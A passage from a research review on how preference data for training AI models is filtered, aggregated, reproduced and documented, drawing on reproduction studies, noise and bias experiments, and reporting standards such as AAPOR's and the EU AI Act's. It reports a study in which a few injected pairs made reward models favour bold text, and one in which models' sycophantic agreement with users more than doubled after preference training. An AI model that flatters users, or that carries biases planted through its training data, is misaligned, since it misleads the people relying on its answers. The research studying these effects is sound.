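The FsfairX experiment is partly circular because Djuhera and colleagues used FsfairX to check UltraFeedback's labels, and UltraFeedback was one of several preference datasets FsfairX was trained on. A second reward model gave broadly similar results on two of the other datasets, but it may share FsfairX's biases.

Selection can strengthen a bias. In a simple example, labelers compare 100 pairs of answers that differ only in length, and choose the longer answer 60 times. The existing reward model always scores the longer answer higher. If the developer drops every pair on which the model's ranking differs from the labelers' choice, all 40 choices of the shorter answer disappear. The successor learns that people always prefer the longer answer, although the original labels supported a reward gap of only 0.41. If a second check restores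 half of the 40, the longer answer still wins 60 of 80 comparisons, and the gap is 1.10. The successor will also look more accurate on the filtered data, because the developer has removed labels it would probably have failed to predict.

In the second stage of its large-scale project, the Skywork team kept preference pairs without further review if the current reward model scored the chosen answer higher. Language models reviewed the rest, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples. The team also used a separate reward model trained only on human-verified data, but no person checked the pairs at this stage.

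These safeguards may have been effective against simple biases. On the part of a benchmark where differences in style make the better answer hardest to recognize, the new 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5%, compared with 49.3% for Skywork's previous model of that size. Biases that the human-verified data shares with the benchmarks would be much harder to detect with benchmark scores.

### Mistakes and contested cases

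The argument for filtering is strongest when a label is plainly wrong, such as a score of 10 for an empty answer. Filtering by consensus or by a reward model's agreement can remove these errors, but it can also remove examples on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether a chatbot should explain how to reduce a medicine's dose or send the user to a doctor. The argument against filtering is strongest for these examples, because without them the reward model learns mostly from easy cases and has to extrapolate to the hard ones.

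Higher benchmark scores don't show whether a filter removed comparisons that have no agreed answer. The new Skywork model scored 96.7% on a set of safety comparisons, up from 93.3% for its predecessor, so its filtering evidently didn't ruin performance on standard safety questions. But such benchmarks need an agreed answer to each question, so they are a poor test of cases without one.

Readers also can't tell from the released file why pairs were removed. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pairs and releases 800. The missing 200 could be empty answers with mistaken scores, or medical questions on which labelers disagreed about whether the model should answer or refuse. The 800 released pairs could be identical in both cases. To tell the difference, a reader needs the discarded rows and the reason for each removal, or at least counts by reason and topic. Argilla could find UltraFeedback's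 error because the original file included critiques to compare with the scores of 10. It could not have made that comparison with only the chosen and rejected answers.

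## Attempts to reproduce alignment results

OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization is a good first test of whether outsiders can repeat an alignment result, because the company released its human judgments, its code and a trained model. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the training process and ran it on the released judgments. (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used.) They list 25 details another team would need to know.

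### Retraining on OpenAI's summary comparisons

Huang and colleagues recovered some of these details from OpenAI's code. For instance, OpenAI's paper gives the wrong formula for the reward model's starting weights, but the code has the right one. When a Reddit post was too long, the code dropped its last paragraph instead of cutting it off mid-sentence.

Huang and colleagues had to guess other details. OpenAI trained its summarizer for a million rounds, each with one post, but the training set has only 116,722 posts. They made "an educated guess" that OpenAI reshuffled the set and went through it between eight and nine times. They also noticed that OpenAI's released model always finished its summaries within 48 tokens (words or parts of words), and suspected that OpenAI had given any summary without an end marker a fixed score of −1 during training, as in an earlier project.

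Huang and colleagues reproduced the main result, that larger models do better, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The reward models of these sizes agreed with the labelers on 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of held-out comparisons, respectively. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

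Two of the four runs with the smallest model failed. They scored higher on the training objective than the other two, but produced sentences with no spaces between the words, and GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

The agreement with OpenAI's findings is good evidence that the method works, but the project used GPT-3.5 instead of people to judge the new summaries. GPT-3.5 may favor long summaries, although the trained models still beat the models they started from when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length. The project also combined the original human judgments with new code and different starting models, so it was not an exact rerun.

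Researchers who have the labelers' judgments can still easily misread the rating scale. OpenAI's data includes a confidence value from 1 to 9. Huang and colleagues took 1 to mean very low confidence and were puzzled that their reward models did well on comparisons rated 1. The table shows how often the largest reward model agreed with the labelers at each confidence value.

| Confidence value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
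|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 79.5% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

Agreement is lowest in the middle of the scale, and the value 5 never appears. A 1 probably meant certainty that one summary was better, and a 9 certainty that the other was. If so, a researcher who dropped the "low-confidence" comparisons would have thrown away some of the clearest judgments in the dataset.

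### Variation from seeds, code and data

A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the data. Huang and colleagues ran each training stage with four seeds. The overall accuracy of their reward models barely changed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. The seed mattered much more in the reinforcement learning stage, where it determined whether a small model worked or failed.

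Code can also affect results. An optional step that rescales the rewards made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 chose them less often. When summaries were of similar length, models trained with and without this step did about equally well.

Accuracy varied far more between batches of judgments than between seeds. The smallest reward model agreed with the labelers on 50.8% of comparisons in one batch, which is close to chance, and on 77.1% in another. Huang and colleagues found little documentation of the batches, so it's hard to tell whether the difficult ones had more similar summaries, different instructions or different labelers. The sources of the summaries probably explain part of the variation, since the held-out comparisons covered 241 pairings of sources, such as two versions of a model, and the training data covered only 47.

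The choice of preference dataset also changes the finished model. In their study of dataset curation, Djuhera and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on five datasets. Its average on one group of general benchmarks rose from 45.4 to between 45.9 and 49.8, depending on the dataset. The scores have no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

None of these experiments measures how much a result would change if the developer collected the same kind of judgments again. Measuring this would require collecting the data several times and training several models on each collection. Suppose a team makes three collections and trains four models on each. If the models' average scores are 60, 64 and 68 for the three collections, and models trained on the same collection differ by only about a point, most of the variation comes from the data.

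### What open pipelines allow others to repeat

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025 and updated them to Olmo 3.1 in December. Ai2 promised "full traceability back to training data" in its Olmo 3 announcement, and the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists the prompt sources and the number of prompts from each.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a chat model whose preference data mostly did not come from human labelers. The data had three parts. In the first, which had 125,000 pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answers and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answers. In the second, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models. The third had 10,000 pairs of synthetic conversations with several turns.

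Because Ai2 published the parts, outsiders could test them separately. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user, more than doubled after preference training. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced a lower rate than training on the large-model and small-model pairs alone. This is strong evidence that the way developers construct pairs can cause behavior they did not intend. Outsiders could not have run this comparison if the dataset had mixed the parts without labels.

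Others can also apply the whole recipe to a new model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) repeated the example-based training, with 2.1 million examples, and the preference training, with 150,000 pairs, on its own models. It left out the final stage, in which a model practices tasks with checkable answers.

Anyone can regenerate the pairs of large-model and small-model answers, since both Qwen models are public. Repeating GPT-4.1's judgments depends on whether OpenAI still offers that version. But even an exact repetition would not show that people prefer the larger model's answers, because the developers assumed this when they built the pairs.

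NVIDIA's recent models rely more on human judgments. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports training its reward model on synthetic safety data, the human-labeled HelpSteer3 dataset, and a "commercially-friendly subset" of Arena's 140,000 conversations. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same collection. To repeat this step exactly, an outside team would need to know which Arena conversations are in the subset. The earlier *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) combined about 50,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 with other data, including in-house pairs, for a total of 82,000. Outsiders can reproduce only the public part of that mixture.

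An open recipe can also depend on human judgments that it doesn't include. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained on prompts from HH-RLHF without using its labels, and scored new answers with a public Skywork reward model. This stage is easy to rerun because it required no new human judgments. But to check the underlying preferences, an outsider would have to trace the Skywork model's training data, which its developers had filtered and partly relabeled.

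In November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models with code, logs and checkpoints from throughout training. Researchers can start from the same checkpoint and change one part of the recipe at a time, which should make it easier to separate the effects of code and data.

### Collecting human judgments again

A second team re-collecting a preference dataset would need new labelers of the same kind as the original ones. The agreement checks at Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier fall well short of this because the second judges were the researchers running the project.

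The nearest well-studied case is human evaluation in natural language processing (NLP), where people rate or compare texts to find out which system writes better. The work resembles preference labeling, and many evaluators come from the same crowdsourcing platforms. But an evaluation reports an average for each system, and averages are easier to reproduce than individual labels. If 60% of people prefer answer A, two randomly chosen people will make the same choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but two random groups of 500 people will usually both get a result within about four percentage points of 60%.

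In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) looked for evaluations that several laboratories could repeat. They started with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022. They excluded those that would cost more than $2,000 in evaluator payments, needed specialists such as doctors, or were otherwise unsuitable, which left 116.

Fewer than 5% of the 116 evaluations were repeatable from public information alone. In 59 papers the number of participants was unclear, and in 37 it was unclear what kind of people they were. Belz and colleagues then wrote to every paper's authors, and 39% replied. Many could not help, most often because they had left the university where they did the work, usually as graduate students, and had not kept the files. Some commercial teams gave business reasons for not helping. After several rounds of questions, only 15 papers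 (13%) had at least one experiment with complete information.

Belz and colleagues chose six experiments to repeat and found errors or design flaws in five of them. In some cases the flaws made the original conclusions unreliable, so repeating the experiments exactly would have had little value. They decided to standardize and correct the experiments first, then run each one twice.

The oldest of these papers were only about four years old, so the details had disappeared quickly. Reporting has since improved, according to *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), but it remains uneven. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that only about half of recent papers with human evaluations of longer texts included the guidelines that evaluators followed.

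### Results of the repeated evaluations

The laboratories in Belz and colleagues' ReproHum project reported their repetitions through a series of workshops called ReproNLP. In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) bring together 26 sets of results from 2023 to 2025. They use CV*, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, corrected for small samples, to measure how far the scores differ. They call values up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium and higher values poor. By those thresholds, eight of the 26 sets were good, 13 medium and five poor.

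The table gives the six evaluations that were new in 2025. The third column shows how many pairs of systems kept the same order.

| What evaluators judged | Number of evaluators | Same order as the original | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most and least informative of four summaries | 7, then 7 | 6 of 6 | 1.1 |
| Which of two rewordings is closer in meaning | Unknown, then 120 and 120 | 6 of 6, both times | 4.1 |
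| Readability of questions and answers, from 1 to 5 | 5, then 5 | 3 of 3 | 25.9 |
| How well a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning, from 0 to 100 | 6, then 6 | 6 of 15 | 29.9 |
| Which of two summaries is better overall | 4, then 4 and 4 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 | 33.9 |
| Whether a definition contains an error | 2, then 2 | 1 of 3 | 58.7 |

Scores can shift without changing a study's conclusion. The second group gave all three systems lower readability scores (3.85 instead of 4.71 for the system under study) but ranked them in the same order. Reward models trained on each group's comparisons might be similar, but models trained to predict the scores would not be. In the study of rewritten sentences, however, the system with the highest original score came last in the repetition.

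The two evaluations based on choices between pairs are the closest to preference labeling. In one, 120 evaluators per repetition answered a narrow question, and the results reproduced very well. In the other, four evaluators per repetition chose which summary was better overall, the sort of question developers often ask in RLHF, and the results were contradictory. The two systems in the second evaluation were also close in quality, so a few different choices could reverse their order.

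Across all 26 sets, results tended to be more stable with more evaluators, fewer response options and comparisons instead of direct ratings. Seven of the nine evaluations with a CV* below 11 offered at most three options. These patterns suggest but don't establish a cause, since the experiments also differed in difficulty and subject. The results are also probably better than those of a typical evaluation, because the original authors supplied detailed information about every experiment.

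### When different people give different answers

Suppose a company reports that 62% of 400 contractors preferred answer A to answer B. A second team shows the same pair to 400 users of the company's model, and 48% prefer A. Chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap, because its standard error is only about 3.5 percentage points.

The second team could then repeat the task with new contractors. If about 62% of them choose A, contractors and users probably have different preferences. If only 49% do, the original figure was unstable or something in the procedure changed. But even a well-established difference between contractors and users counts against the original study only if the study was supposed to describe users.

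| What the company said it measured | What the users' 48% means |
|---|---|
| The preferences of its contractors | The original result can stand, and users differ |
| The preferences of its users | The original result was wrong, if the second sample represents users well |
| "Human preferences", with no population named | Readers can't tell whether the original result failed |

Two studies tried to repeat a human evaluation of DExperts, a method for controlling generated text. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce the original fluency results. They had no access to the original participants or to each person's responses. In the other study, *ReproHum #0927-3*, evaluators gave higher scores than the original evaluators did, both to DExperts and to the methods it was compared with. Without the original individual responses, it is hard to say whether the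 groups had different standards or a few people's scores caused the difference in averages.

In their 2025 overview, Belz and colleagues tried using language models to decide between conflicting results. For the definitions task, both original evaluators found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. The second pair found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%. The language models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85%, which supports the original study because it puts the systems in the same order. Using language models this way makes sense here because whether a definition is wrong doesn't depend on who reads it.

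For matters of taste, a language model can't settle the question in the same way. Belz and colleagues caution that a group of evaluators who disagree with the others may have done nothing wrong and simply be an outlier. A group is an outlier only relative to some population. Four people who like short summaries may be unusual among crowdworkers but typical of the busy professionals who will use the system.

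## Which omissions change results most

An omission about preference data does the most harm if the unreported choice greatly changes the trained model, if developers usually leave it out, and if readers can't recover it from the released data. The size of the effect is the hardest of these to judge, because few researchers have varied several choices while keeping the rest of the pipeline fixed. Ali and colleagues, whose five aggregation rules appeared earlier, have come closest to doing this.

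### Different training sets from the same ratings

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person rated five chatbot responses on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The responses came from an uncensored model, which was sometimes given an instruction, such as to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy.

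The researchers then built several training sets from the toxicity ratings and used DPO to fine-tune seven models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on each. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1. The table gives the average reduction in toxicity compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

| Choice | Reduction in toxicity | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | All ratings kept 0.242; averaged 0.229; majority vote 0.158; one random rater 0.146; full consensus 0.039 | 0.203 |
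| Rating scale | Five points 0.242; three points 0.225; two points 0.198 | 0.044 |
| Raters' gender | Lower toxicity with women's ratings than with men's | 0.035 |

At face value, keeping all the ratings instead of taking a majority vote mattered about twice as much as the rating scale or the raters' gender. The training algorithm also had a large effect. When the researchers trained for both low toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by 0.020.

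Raters disagreed on 85.3% of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs, so requiring full consensus left roughly 260 for training. Any rule that discarded so much data might have done badly, so the result is weak evidence about consensus itself.

The way the researchers broke ties is a more likely explanation for the weakness of majority vote than the amount of data, since averaging also produces one label per response and did nearly as well as keeping all 5,475 toxicity ratings. Each response had about three raters, who chose among five options. If they chose "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", the average rounds to "neutral", but no option has a majority, so the researchers picked one of the three at random. Majority vote was therefore often the same as using one random rater, which may be why the two rules gave such similar results. When three labelers choose between two answers and can't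 call a tie, there is always a majority, so this experiment is weaker evidence against majority vote in ordinary preference data.

The comparison of rating scales has a different limitation, because all raters used the five-point scale and the researchers merged the categories into two afterwards. The researchers therefore measured how much information merging discards, but not how people would answer if they saw only two options. The two-point version also left out neutral ratings, so it had less data.

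The gender comparison is between ratings from women alone and ratings from men alone, so a more typical imbalance would probably have a smaller effect on toxicity. But the choice of raters mattered more for emotional awareness than for toxicity. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Each gap is more than half of the 0.083 gain from training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness. For toxicity, the gender gap is about a seventh of the training effect. Ali and colleagues didn't test aggregation rules on emotional awareness, so their results don't show that aggregation generally matters more than the choice of raters.

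GPT-4o-mini, the AI judge, gave lower scores to models trained on ratings from conservative and Black participants, even though these participants had rated the original responses as *more* emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did. The judge's scoring may be closer to that of the liberal and White participants, which further complicates the comparison. Two experts agreed with 85% of its scores on 50 responses, but this sample is too small to settle the question.

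All the prompts concerned gender, and all seven models were uncensored, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other topics or to ordinary chat models. The researchers gave everyone the same instructions. They removed about 25% of recruits for failing attention checks, rushing or giving uniform answers, but didn't test how this changed the models. The experiment therefore can't show whether instructions or filtering matter more than aggregation.

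### Random and systematic errors

Researchers have also added known errors to preference data and measured the effect. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels and found that reward models tolerate random errors well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced varying shares of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, was 80.4% with 25% random labels, 72.2% with 75%, and close to chance when all were random.

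A reward model's accuracy might not reveal the damage to the language model trained with it, so Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the final language model in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated a large reward model's choices as correct, corrupted a known share of them, and used DPO to train a smaller model on the result. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the smaller model's answers beat those it gave before DPO.

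When fewer than 30% of the preference labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of error reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, training improved the model slightly. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences on one benchmark were wrong. Real datasets may therefore contain enough errors to do some harm, but probably not enough to ruin the model.

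In the same study, three kinds of labeling error did similar harm at the same rate, but none favored a particular feature, such as length. Suppose labelers compare 1,000 pairs of equally good answers that differ only in whether they use bold text, and each style wins 500 times. Reversing 5% of the labels at random leaves the split roughly even. But if all 50 reversed labels change from plain text to bold, bold wins 550 to 450. The reward gap is then ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20, and with τ = 0.1 the optimal model's odds of using bold rise about sevenfold.

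Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed from UltraFeedback all the pairs containing bold text, then added a small number in which the two answers had the same text but only the preferred one was in bold. They tested the reward model on 200 new pairs that differed only in bolding.

| Share of biased pairs added | Reward model prefers bold |
|---|---|
| None | 57.5% |
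| 0.14% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% |

Chance could explain the smallest increase but not the largest. Adding 0.70% biased pairs means adding at most about 500 pairs. In a similar test with lists, the preference for lists rose from 51.0% to 77.5%. Llama 3 8B used more bold text and lists after DPO with the biased reward models, but it also did so after DPO with the original reward model, so the added pairs don't explain the whole increase.

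The experiment's design made a small bias powerful. The two responses in each added pair differed only in formatting, and no other training pair contained bold text, so nothing in the data counteracted the preference for bold. In an ordinary dataset, some plain answers would beat worse answers in bold, which would weaken the effect. The result is good evidence that a small, consistent error can matter more than a large random one, but 0.70% is not a general threshold.

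Some systematic errors do little damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, consistently shifting the ratings hardly affected performance, presumably because the order of the answers stayed mostly the same. A labeler who is equally harsh on every answer may therefore do less harm than one who is harsh only on short answers.

Correcting errors also requires knowing what kind they are. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels in HH-RLHF so that shorter answers won more often. When at least 20% of the labels were reversed, a training method designed for noisy labels did worse than plain DPO. Deleting the affected data doesn't always work well either. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) repeated the test with bold text and lists and found that removing the biased pairs only partly removed the preference for formatting and substantially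 lowered performance on RewardBench.

Instructions, screen layout and filtering rules can bias thousands of judgments toward the same kind of answer. If a developer doesn't report them, readers can't tell whether errors in the data are likely to cancel out. Omitting the number of careless mistakes is less serious, as long as they are random and not too common.

### What readers can recover from the data

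Readers can redo a step only if the release contains the data that went into it. With labeler-level data, they can replace a majority vote with an average. They can merge five-point ratings into two categories, but they can't recover the original ratings from the merged ones. Labeler-level data also doesn't let them recover the instructions or the discarded rows.

HH-RLHF shows how much the missing information can matter. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model trained partly on this dataset scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo also tended to disagree with the human labels on these pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that its own model disagreed with, and a language model trained on the altered data improved more than one trained on the original labels.

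Many of the disputed labels may therefore be mistakes. But AI models may also share tastes that the workers didn't have, and readers can't tell mistakes from differences in taste when each pair has only one judgment.

When the instructions are missing, researchers can try to infer what labelers rewarded. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) gave a language model pairs of answers along with the human choices and asked it to suggest rules that would explain those choices, such as "select the more polite output". They grouped similar rules, tested one from each group, and kept those that best predicted the choices. A second model then used this short list to judge new pairs.

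Inferring rules from labelers' choices can reveal preferences that a developer may not have intended. On PRISM, a rule favoring answers with numbered lists matched labelers' choices about 72% of the time when it applied. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit that measures how strongly datasets reward particular traits, found that MultiPref rewards bold and italic text considerably more than PRISM does. But Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of rules may explain the same choices equally well, and that a rule may match people's choices even if they never used it.

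A list of rules can also be applied in different ways. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested this method on three datasets with six sets of models. An AI judge that read the inferred rules predicted about 65% of new choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also applied each rule separately and took a majority vote. The vote agreed with the judge only 73% of the time, although both used the same rules. For example, "prefer accurate answers" and "prefer short answers" don't determine a choice when the accurate answer is longer. Different models also interpreted the same rules differently. Rewriting the weaker rules raised agreement between the vote and the judge to 78%.

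*What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), by Movva, Milli and colleagues, uses a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, then measures which of them predict the labels. Across seven datasets, predictions from these features achieved about 67% of a standard reward model's improvement over chance. On Community Alignment, 60% of labelers' written explanations matched at least one feature found in the pair they described, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features absent from that pair. The method therefore detects some of the reasons people give, although an AI judge decided what counted as a match.

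Movva and colleagues also found a potentially dangerous pattern in Arena's data. After accounting for length, answers that refused a request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, often because voters preferred a toxic alternative. Relabeling the harmful examples improved a reward model's safety score by 37% without reducing its overall performance. Readers can therefore find and correct some systematic problems without knowing what the labelers were told.

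Inferred preferences still don't reveal the instructions workers received. In HH-RLHF, answers that go along with violent or illegal requests are 14 percentage points less likely to win. As described earlier, the workers picked the *more* harmful answer, so this preference describes the final labels correctly but might lead a reader to think Anthropic told workers to choose the safer one. Methods that infer preferences also can't detect a preference about something that never differs between the two answers.

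Asking labelers what they value doesn't solve the problem either. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said was important with their ratings of 29,347 responses. People who valued an attribute, such as creativity, tended to favor models that others saw as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on text-based measures of it. Specific requests were more informative. For example, people who asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in their ratings.

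Chen and colleagues also found lasting differences between people, but the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate one person's criteria well. Personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11. Readers therefore can't learn much about individual labelers from labeler codes if each labeler made only a few judgments.

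### A provisional ranking

The ranking below is for readers who want to interpret a result or collect the judgments again. Readers who only want to retrain a model on the released labels don't need the instructions or the discarded rows. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their effect sizes can't be compared directly, and the order is a matter of judgment.

| Place | Omission | Evidence of its effect | Usual reporting | Can readers recover it? | Confidence in place |
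|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions and screen | Reward models preferred harmful replies 52.4% of the time after training on helpfulness labels and 3.7% after training on harmlessness labels | None from four major developers in 2025 | No, although they can infer some preferences | Moderate |
| 2 | Filtering rule and discarded judgments | Two cleaning rules moved a safety dataset's score from 6.32 to 3.27 or 8.48 | General phrases | No | Moderate |
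| 3 | Aggregation rule | Toxicity fell by 0.158 with majority vote and 0.242 with all ratings | No mention by the same four developers | Yes, with labeler-level data | Low to moderate |
| 4 | How the developer generated and paired answers | More varied answers raised win rates on chosen values from near chance to about 70–90% | No good count | Partly, from the answers themselves | Low |
| 5 | Who the labelers were | Gaps of 0.035 for toxicity and 0.049 for emotional awareness | Little for recent models | Only if the release records their characteristics | Low |
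| 6 | Rating scale and conversion | A gap of 0.044 in toxicity | Mostly described, but unevenly | Yes, if the release includes the original ratings | Moderate |

Instructions rank first because they determine what a label means, developers rarely publish them, and inferred preferences are a poor substitute. The evidence in the table probably exaggerates the effect of a typical omission, because developers usually disclose whether they asked for helpfulness or harmlessness, but not how labelers should handle conflicts and difficult cases. The tests of screen layout described earlier found smaller effects, but they involved classifying tweets. None of the experiments here varied detailed instructions for a modern chatbot.

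Filtering could reasonably rank first instead, since the evidence for it comes from models trained on preference data. But the effects vary widely between filters, and unstable training may explain part of the largest effect.

Where aggregation ranks among these omissions depends heavily on which data are released. If the release includes every labeler's judgment, readers can test other aggregation rules themselves, and the omission hardly matters. If it includes only majority labels, readers can't recover the individual judgments, and aggregation could move up to second place. The Borda result described earlier gives a theoretical reason to take this omission seriously.

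How developers generate answers appears to have a large effect on results, but the evidence relies heavily on an AI judge. Failing to report the generation method ranks below failing to report aggregation because readers of a public dataset can see the answers and check how much they vary. They can't do this for a private dataset, where the omission could easily rank higher.

Missing information about who the labelers were is the hardest omission to rank. It may matter little when nearly everyone would choose the same answer, but a great deal for emotional or political topics. If a developer says that its model reflects the public's values, leaving out who the labelers were is at least as serious as leaving out the instructions, because readers can't tell whether the labelers resembled the public.

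## Reporting standards and whether they have worked

Researchers have several templates for documenting human judgments. Most cover instructions or recruitment in some form, but few would lead a developer to report who dropped out or how it combined labelers' votes.

*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, is a general list of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and maintenance. Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018, describe whose language a text dataset contains and who annotated it. Shimorina and Belz designed the Human Evaluation Datasheet for experiments in which people judge the output of language systems. Total Error Sheets for Datasets apply the total survey error framework to data from online platforms, such as social media posts. Authors must complete a checklist when they submit a paper to NeurIPS, a large machine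 learning conference, or to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology. The last column covers the rules that AAPOR, the US survey researchers' association, wrote for polls and similar research.

| | Datasheets | Data statements | Human Evaluation Datasheet | Total Error Sheets | NeurIPS and ACL checklists | AAPOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
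| Instructions | Collection procedure, not exact wording | Who wrote the guidelines, not their text | Exact wording | Labeling method, as a source of error | Full text and screenshots | Exact wording and presentation |
| Recruitment | Who took part and their pay | Annotators' backgrounds | Number, type and recruitment of evaluators | Mainly the platform's users, not labelers | Pay (both); recruitment and backgrounds (ACL) | Source, eligibility, quotas and incentives |
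| Nonresponse | Gaps in records, not people who declined | No | No direct question | Missing users or posts | No | Counts for calculating participation rates |
| Aggregation | Only under labeling in general | No | How responses become scores | Only under processing in general | No | Weights and coding method |
| Filtering | Cleaning, and whether raw data survives | No | Quality checks | Removal of users or posts | No direct question | Checks and exclusions |

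The Human Evaluation Datasheet fits preference data most closely, although it has a gap in its coverage of nonresponse. The labeling question in an ordinary datasheet is so general that a developer could answer it without revealing whether they used majority vote.

### Disclosure rules for polls

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), AAPOR's rulebook, lists 12 items that researchers must disclose when they release results. Researchers must also state when they did not weight the data, took no steps to check its quality, or could not get a detail from the company that collected it. Preference data would benefit from the same requirement, because a reader who finds no filtering rule in a lab's technical report can't tell whether the lab filtered nothing or left the rule out.

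AAPOR's 2021 *Disclosure Standards* require researchers to supply a second group of details within 30 days of a request. This group includes coder training, screening procedures, dropout from survey panels, and the counts needed to calculate response or participation rates.

AAPOR added rules on AI in June 2026. Researchers now have to identify AI-generated responses and say which tasks AI performed and where people checked its work. They may not call AI-generated data a "poll" or a "survey". A comparable rule for preference data would stop a developer from describing an AI judge's choices as human preferences.

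AAPOR's voluntary scheme, described in *Transparency Initiative*, adds an outside check. Since October 2014, AAPOR has invited survey organizations to pledge to follow the disclosure rules. Two committee members review two sample reports from each applicant, and the committee checks two recent reports every two years after that. Reviewers check whether the details are disclosed but don't judge the methods. AAPOR verified 91 companies in 2025, according to *Our Collective Impact*. Even members leave gaps, and AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Update* singles out incomplete descriptions of the people a sample could not reach.

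Authors complete the conference checklists without any comparable check, and Mei and colleagues observe that peer reviewers rarely audit the answers. Journals can demand more. *Appendix A*, a template for journal authors, requires every article to include the AAPOR details for each data source and a reason for any item that does not apply.

AAPOR's rules also require a member that hires another company to collect data to request the details from it. AAPOR offers contract wording that protects the researchers' duty to disclose, and AI labs could negotiate similar wording before they sign a labeling vendor's default contract.

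### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, including large language models, to document them. The public receives only a summary of the training content, which providers write using a European Commission template. The summary covers data from every stage of training, including alignment, but the template focuses on types and sources of data. A provider can complete it without publishing labelers' instructions, the rule for combining votes or the number of discarded judgments.

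Regulators can get much more information than the public. On request, providers must give the EU's AI Office and national authorities technical documentation that covers how they obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered data, how many data points they used, and how they looked for bias. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also describe alignment and fine-tuning. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 includes a form with an entry for the methods and resources used to annotate data, which is also for authorities, not the public. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter account of its data. Providers of open models without systemic risk don't have to prepare the documents for authorities or other companies, but they must still publish the public summary.

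The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from August 2, 2025, and allowed the Commission to enforce them from August 2, 2026. It gave providers of models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2, 2027 to comply.

These rules could help a regulator find out how a lab filtered its preference data. They are of little use to a researcher who wants to reproduce a result, because authorities must keep trade secrets confidential. The Act also doesn't specify how detailed an account of "filtering" must be, although the Commission can ask for more information.

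### What researchers report in practice

Two audits measured how much researchers report about human judgments. Both cover academic papers on language technology, so they show how well the checklists work for researchers who have to complete them, but not what AI labs do.

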